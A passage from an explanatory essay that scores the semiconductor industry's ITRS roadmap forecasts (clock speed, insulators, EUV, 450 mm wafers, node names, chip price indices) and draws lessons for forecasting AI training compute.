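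Voltage explains much of the error. The power a circuit uses for switching is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

For 2016, the 2001 edition assumed a supply of 0.4 volts and allowed 288 watts. The 2007 edition assumed 0.8 volts and allowed 198 watts. Doubling the voltage quadruples the energy of each switch. If the capacitance stays the same, the frequency that fits the newer figures is:

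28.8 × (198 / 288) × (0.4 / 0.8)² ≈ 4.9 GHz

That is close to the clock speed of the fastest chips that companies built. The agreement is partly luck, because capacitance changed, and the 2007 edition still forecast 9.2 GHz for 2016. But the calculation suggests that the largest error in the 2001 clock forecast was assuming that voltage would keep falling.

### Insulators, lithography and wafers

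An insulator separates the wires on a chip. The lower its dielectric constant, the faster signals travel and the less power they need. Silicon dioxide, the traditional material, has a constant of about 4. The 1997 edition called for an effective value between 1.5 and 2 by 2003, but that year manufacturers were only moving to materials with a constant of about 3. Many of the insulators with lower constants were too weak or porous to survive manufacturing. A Japanese presentation of the 2007 edition, ITRS (2007), announced a slower schedule based on materials realistic for production.

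Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, much shorter than the 193 nm used by earlier machines. In the late 1990s, its developers were aiming for production in the mid-2000s. The chip makers Samsung and TSMC did not use it in mass production until 2018 and 2019, respectively.

Feature sizes kept shrinking even though extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was late. A presentation by Japan's roadmap committee, STRJ (2008), lists two candidate methods for a half-pitch of 45 nm: immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the chip, and immersion combined with double patterning, in which the manufacturer prints one layer in two passes. These methods let companies keep using 193 nm light for another decade. A forecaster who based predictions of feature sizes on when EUV would be ready would have been much too pessimistic.

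The roadmap's record on EUV is hard to score because its editors presented candidate technologies only as illustrations and said that listing one was not an endorsement.

The roadmaps' forecasts of larger wafers were much clearer. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make many chips at once. Increasing its diameter from 300 mm to 450 mm gives 2.25 times the area and should make each chip cheaper.

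| Forecast made in | Start of 450 mm production |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 2013 |
| 2007 | 2012 |
| 2009, committee | 2014 to 2016 |
| 2009, one working group | 2018 |

No company has begun production on 450 mm wafers, and an industry consortium developing the equipment wound down around the end of 2016.

The working group based its 2018 forecast on a historical comparison. Suppliers had taken about seven years to take 300 mm wafers from development to production, and the group expected development of 450 mm wafers to begin in 2011. This was the most cautious of the forecasts, but it still assumed the move to 450 mm would happen.

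The 2009 edition explains why it might not. Factories for 300 mm wafers had paid off only at investments of around $4 billion or more, and a 450 mm factory would probably cost even more. Few chip makers could afford one, so equipment makers had reason to doubt they would sell enough machines to recover their development costs. The obstacle was more economic than physical, and an extrapolation of past wafer sizes doesn't account for it.

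### Targets or predictions

The roadmap stressed that many of these numbers were meant to show suppliers and researchers what the industry would need to keep its historical pace, not to predict what would happen. Its tables marked a figure in red if nobody knew a manufacturable way to reach it. The 2009 edition said that red figures were only warnings, and that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation".

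On this view, reaching a target shows that coordination worked, and missing a red one shows that the warning was justified. This defence has some merit, because equipment suppliers have to deliver early versions of their machines two or three years before production starts, and a shared date lets them invest with less risk that their customers won't be ready. The 2009 edition acknowledges that the roadmap was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies measured themselves against it.

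Publishing the roadmap could also make its forecasts less accurate. According to the 2001 edition, companies often treated the targets as dates to beat, which quickly made many of the figures obsolete. That may be one reason companies reached feature sizes earlier than forecast.

But if red figures can't be scored as forecasts, most of a 15-year table can't be scored either, because the foreword of the 2001 edition says that red areas mostly began within five years. The colour was also a poor guide to which targets the industry would miss. The 1999 edition warned of a "100 nm wall" that could stop progress by 2005, and the 2001 edition said the industry might hit it as early as 2003. Companies got past 100 nm on schedule. The outcome alone can't show whether the warning helped by directing research to the problem or the problem was easier than it looked.

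The clock frequency forecasts were not useful even as warnings. In *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), roadmap committee member Bob Doering called the proposed 2005 targets "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures. The 2005 edition projected that clock frequency would rise 17% a year until 2022, although actual frequency had almost stopped rising. Earlier editions had mentioned heat mainly as a reason not to divide a processor's work into very short steps. The roadmap's clock model did not include a limit on total power until 2007, after designers had reached that limit.

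Readers also used the targets as predictions. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, a chart from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, combines measured speeds for 1976 to 1999 with ITRS targets for 2001 to 2016, so the last 15 of its 40 years show the industry's plans.

### Extrapolating without a roadmap

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how well extending past trends would have predicted the costs of 53 technologies, including chips, chemicals and energy equipment. For each technology, they estimated the average rate of improvement in the years before a past date, extrapolated from it, and compared the forecast with what happened next.

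They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the typical error of a forecast is:

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The τ inside the root comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. When the forecast covers more years than the past data, this error contributes more than the future shocks do. With five years of data, the typical forecast error is 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five, 5.5K after ten and 10K after 20.

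Farmer and Lafond also allowed for correlation between the shocks in neighbouring years, which makes the errors larger, and for error in the estimate of K. With these adjustments, the formula matched the sizes of the actual errors well across technologies and horizons. An extrapolation can therefore come with a realistic error range, which the roadmap tables lacked.

Most of the 53 technologies had no industry-wide roadmap, yet their costs followed trends steady enough to extrapolate. Chip features might therefore have kept shrinking at a regular rate without a roadmap acting as a self-fulfilling prophecy. However, Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly improved, so their results are weaker evidence about technologies that stall early.

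Clock frequency is a hard test for the method. Young's figures are 0.1 GHz in 1991, 0.4 in 1997 and 2.0 in 2001, an average rise of 35% a year. Extending that rate to 2016 gives about 180 GHz. The two intervals imply a K of about 0.27 in natural logarithms, and with m = 10 and τ = 15, the typical error is a factor of five. Intel actually reached 4 GHz, 45 times lower than the extrapolation, which is a miss of 2.3 typical errors on a log scale. Under the formula, such a miss was unlikely but possible, though three data points are a weak basis for K. The roadmap's forecast of 28.8 GHz was much closer because it took into account that designers were running out of ways to shorten the steps.

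### What a node name measures

A single number could describe a generation of chips as long as all the important dimensions shrank together. They had already begun to shrink at different rates by 2001, when the industry was introducing the "130 nm" node.

| Dimension in the 2001 tables | Size in 2001 |
|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch | 130 nm |
| Processor half-pitch | 150 nm |
| Processor gate length as printed | 90 nm |
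| Processor gate length after etching | 65 nm |

The node labels also needed correcting. Earlier editions had rounded the later nodes to 100, 70, 50 and 35 nm, which drifted from exact reductions by a factor of 0.7. The 2001 edition replaced them with 90, 65, 45 and 32 nm. Some regions kept the old labels, so their milestones fell a year earlier than those of regions using the new ones, although both described the same trend.

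By 2009 the roadmap no longer used the term "technology node". Flash memory, DRAM and processors were shrinking at different rates, and press releases were announcing "node acceleration" without defining it. The roadmap's editors expected others to keep using the term and hoped they would say what they meant by it.

Companies kept node names such as "7 nm" as marketing labels. In TSMC's "7 nm" process of 2018, the closest metal wires repeat every 40 nm (a half-pitch of 20 nm) and transistor gates repeat every 57 nm. Intel's "10 nm" process fitted slightly more transistors into the same area than TSMC's "7 nm". In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its "10 nm" process "Intel 7".

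Engineers have proposed several replacements. In 2017 Mark Bohr of Intel suggested a weighted average of transistor density in two standard building blocks, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop, which stores one bit:

density = 0.6 × (transistors per mm² in the logic gate) + 0.4 × (transistors per mm² in the flip-flop)

By this measure, Intel went from 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre at "14 nm" to 100.8 million at "10 nm", a gain of 2.7 times. Closer spacing of gates and wires accounts for a factor of only 1.9, and the rest came from redesigning the building blocks. The names would imply a factor of 2.0, the square of 14/10. A forecast that "density will double" would therefore be right by the names, slightly too high by the spacing and much too low by transistors per square millimetre.

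*A Density Metric for Semiconductor Technology* (Wong et al., 2020) proposed three numbers instead of one: the densities of logic transistors, main memory, and the connections between the two. A processor that spends much of its time waiting for data may benefit more from better connections than from more transistors. The IRDS has promoted a label that gives the gate pitch, the metal pitch and the number of stacked transistor layers. A process labeled G48M36T1 has gates 48 nm apart, wires 36 nm apart and one layer of transistors. Anyone with the right microscope can check that label, but it leaves out design improvements like Intel's.

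### Whether prices kept falling

Smaller features mattered to most customers because they made computing cheaper. In *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, Gargini writes that the cost of a transistor or memory bit had fallen by an average of 25% to 30% a year.

The roadmap's own cost tables can't show whether that continued. The 2001 and 2007 editions both give a DRAM production cost for 2007 of 0.96 millionths of a cent per bit. Both figures are "affordable" costs, which the editors calculated from the historical rate by halving the cost every two years. Because neither was measured, the 2007 edition's figure is no evidence that the 2001 edition's was accurate.

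Official statisticians collect chip prices, but they have to decide how to compare chips of different quality. The US producer price index follows the price of the same chip over time. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300, then introduces one that is 50% faster at the same price and keeps selling the old one for $300. The index records no fall, although customers can now get 50% more speed for their money.

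A hedonic index uses a regression to adjust for quality:

ln(price) = aₜ + β × ln(performance)

β is how strongly price rises with performance, and aₜ is the part of the price level in year t that performance doesn't explain. In the example, a β of 1 makes the quality-adjusted price fall by 33%. If β is 0.5, it falls by 18%. As with software efficiency, the answer depends on an estimated slope.

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, argues that the official price index for processors had become misleading. Intel used to cut the price of old processors when better ones arrived, so tracking the prices of individual chips captured much of the improvement. In the 2000s, Intel began leaving the list prices of old chips almost unchanged. From about 2009 to 2013, the official index fell by less than 10% a year, while the paper's hedonic index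 fell by more than 40% a year. Over four years, an annual decline of 10% brings a price down to 66% of its starting level, while an annual decline of 40% brings it down to 13%.

Kenneth Flamm was less optimistic in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018). He examined manufacturing costs and chip characteristics as well as prices, and found evidence that improvement had really slowed. Both studies found that processors kept improving in value for money, but they differ on whether the old pace continued. The answer depends largely on which prices an index uses and which chip features it counts as quality. A forecaster who predicts falling chip prices, as Cotra did for the price per FLOP, should therefore name the index in advance.

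### How far the comparison with AI goes

The clock forecast had the same structure as a compute-based AI forecast. It predicted that a measurable input, feature size, would improve at a certain rate, and assumed that a useful result, speed, would follow. Feature size shrank on schedule, but speed did not increase as predicted. In the terms used for the invented AI forecast, the input milestone was right and the conditional forecast was wrong. Feature size and clock frequency were both known, so everyone could see this, and engineers could trace the failure to voltage and power instead of arguing about whether the transistors had really shrunk.

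If AI failed to reach a predicted capability on time, outsiders would have trouble making the same diagnosis. They might not know the training compute, and effective compute also depends on the choice of reference model. Half-pitch, by contrast, is a length defined without reference to older chips, so values from 2001 and 2016 can be compared directly.

Semiconductor node names stayed in use after their meaning changed, which is a warning for AI forecasters about their own labels. But the change was fairly harmless to anyone who looked closely, because analysts can buy a "7 nm" chip, cut it open and measure its gates and wires under an electron microscope. They can also run the chip and measure its speed without relying on its maker's claims.

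A customer who buys access to an AI model can test what it does, but can't measure how much computation went into training it, because the finished model contains no reliable record of its training. Even someone who downloads the model's parameters can't read the number of training tokens from them.

Measurement error grows when forecasters extrapolate. Suppose they estimate the size of the largest training run at two dates three years apart and extend the line for another three years. If each estimate is as uncertain as one that Epoch AI labels "Confident", measurement error alone typically puts the projection off by a factor of about 4.5. If they could measure both training runs to within about 5%, as analysts might measure the half-pitch of a chip, the typical error would be about 12%. Farmer and Lafond's formula would add the effect of real changes in the trend to both of these errors.

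The way the industry used its roadmaps is also hard to copy. Hundreds of experts from competing companies and their suppliers agreed on common definitions and published the results. The leading AI developers have no comparable shared table of past and planned training runs. The forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* came from people outside the companies, who had to reconstruct figures that a roadmap committee could have requested from its members.

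AI forecasts might still become partly self-fulfilling where they concern hardware. If developers and chip makers expect demand for computing power to grow, they can order equipment and build data centres years ahead, much as the chip industry prepared for new nodes. They can't order a tenfold gain in software efficiency in the same way, because no one knows in advance how much hiring researchers or buying more computing power for experiments will improve it.
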